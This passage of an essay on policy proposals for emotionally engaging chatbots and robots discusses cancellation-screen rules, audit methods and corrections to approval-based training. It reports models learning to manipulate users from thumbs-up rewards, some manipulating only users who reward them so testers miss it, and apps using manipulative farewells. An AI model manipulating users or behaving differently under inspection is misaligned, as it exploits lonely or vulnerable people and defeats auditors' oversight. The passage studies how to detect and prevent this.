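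There is less reason to make every voice and face plainer for adults. The neutral voice in the ChatGPT trial was no better for people than the engaging one, and a care-home resident who loves her robotic seal would be worse off if a regulator made it plainer.

A narrower rule would restrict the character only when users are paying or leaving. The avatar could chat and smile as usual at other times, but on the cancellation screen it would have to look neutral or disappear. Users who enjoy the character would lose almost nothing. The company might not lose much either, since manipulative farewells in De Freitas's study made people more inclined to stop using the app. The rule would need an exception so that a chatbot could delay someone whose goodbye suggests suicide.

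Outsiders could check compliance with this rule as De Freitas's team did, by saying goodbye 200 times and counting the manipulative replies. If an app manipulated people in 1.5% of farewells, the chance of seeing no examples in 200 independent attempts would be 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 5%. Finding none therefore suggests a true rate below roughly 1.5%.

That works only if the app treats testers as it treats its customers. Williams and colleagues trained models that manipulated only the few users who rewarded them, and two hundred cheerful testers could miss such behaviour. Inspectors would need test accounts that sound lonely, grieving or confused, with enough history for the app to recognise them. They would also need to record the screen and the sound, because a transcript would leave out facial expressions and tone of voice.

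### Changing what the training rewards

A learned plea may return after the next round of training, so a company could also stop rewarding the model for longer conversations. That wouldn't be enough to prevent manipulation, because Williams's models learned to manipulate people from thumbs-up ratings, with no reward for time. The company would also have to stop training on users' approval, or check that approval against something else.

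The drawback is that users' reactions also contain useful information. People give a thumbs down when an answer is wrong or a voice is unpleasant, and a model trained without this feedback would probably perform worse. Outsiders also can't see a training reward by using the product, so an auditor would need access to the company's training records, which Article 34 of the Digital Fairness Act might help a court or regulator obtain.

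Another option is to keep the ratings but correct them. A pilot study by Eggers and colleagues suggested that people give a cute robot kinder feedback. The team also tried a correction for over-generous users in a simple computer game. If each positive response is worth +1 and each negative one −1, and two-thirds of responses are positive whatever the robot does, an average step earns 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 of a point, even when the robot is only walking in circles. Subtracting 1/3 from every step reduces that average to zero.

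Cuteness needs a more careful correction. In the earlier invented example, a cute robot that succeeded 30% of the time got 64% approval, and a plain one that succeeded 50% of the time got 63%. Subtracting each robot's own average approval would also erase the credit for being good at the job. The company should first show people clips of identical successes and failures with each face. If the cute face adds ten points to approval of both successes and failures, subtracting ten leaves the cute robot with 54%, compared with 63% for the plain one.

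Users lose little, because they can keep the face they like and get a robot that drops fewer things. But the correction has to fit the people giving the feedback. The bonus for cuteness may differ between owners or fade after a month, and a simulation whose users are programmed to be generous can't show how well anyone would estimate this variation in a real home.

The method also depends on knowing whether the robot succeeded. That can be checked when the task is to put a toy in the right place, but there is no such test for a companion's conversation. If an owner rates an evening's chat highly, part of that rating may come from the robot's face and part from having had a good evening, and she may not distinguish the two. The company could ask her a month later whether she was glad she had stayed. That would identify subscribers who felt tricked, but probably not those who had become too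 dependent to imagine having left.
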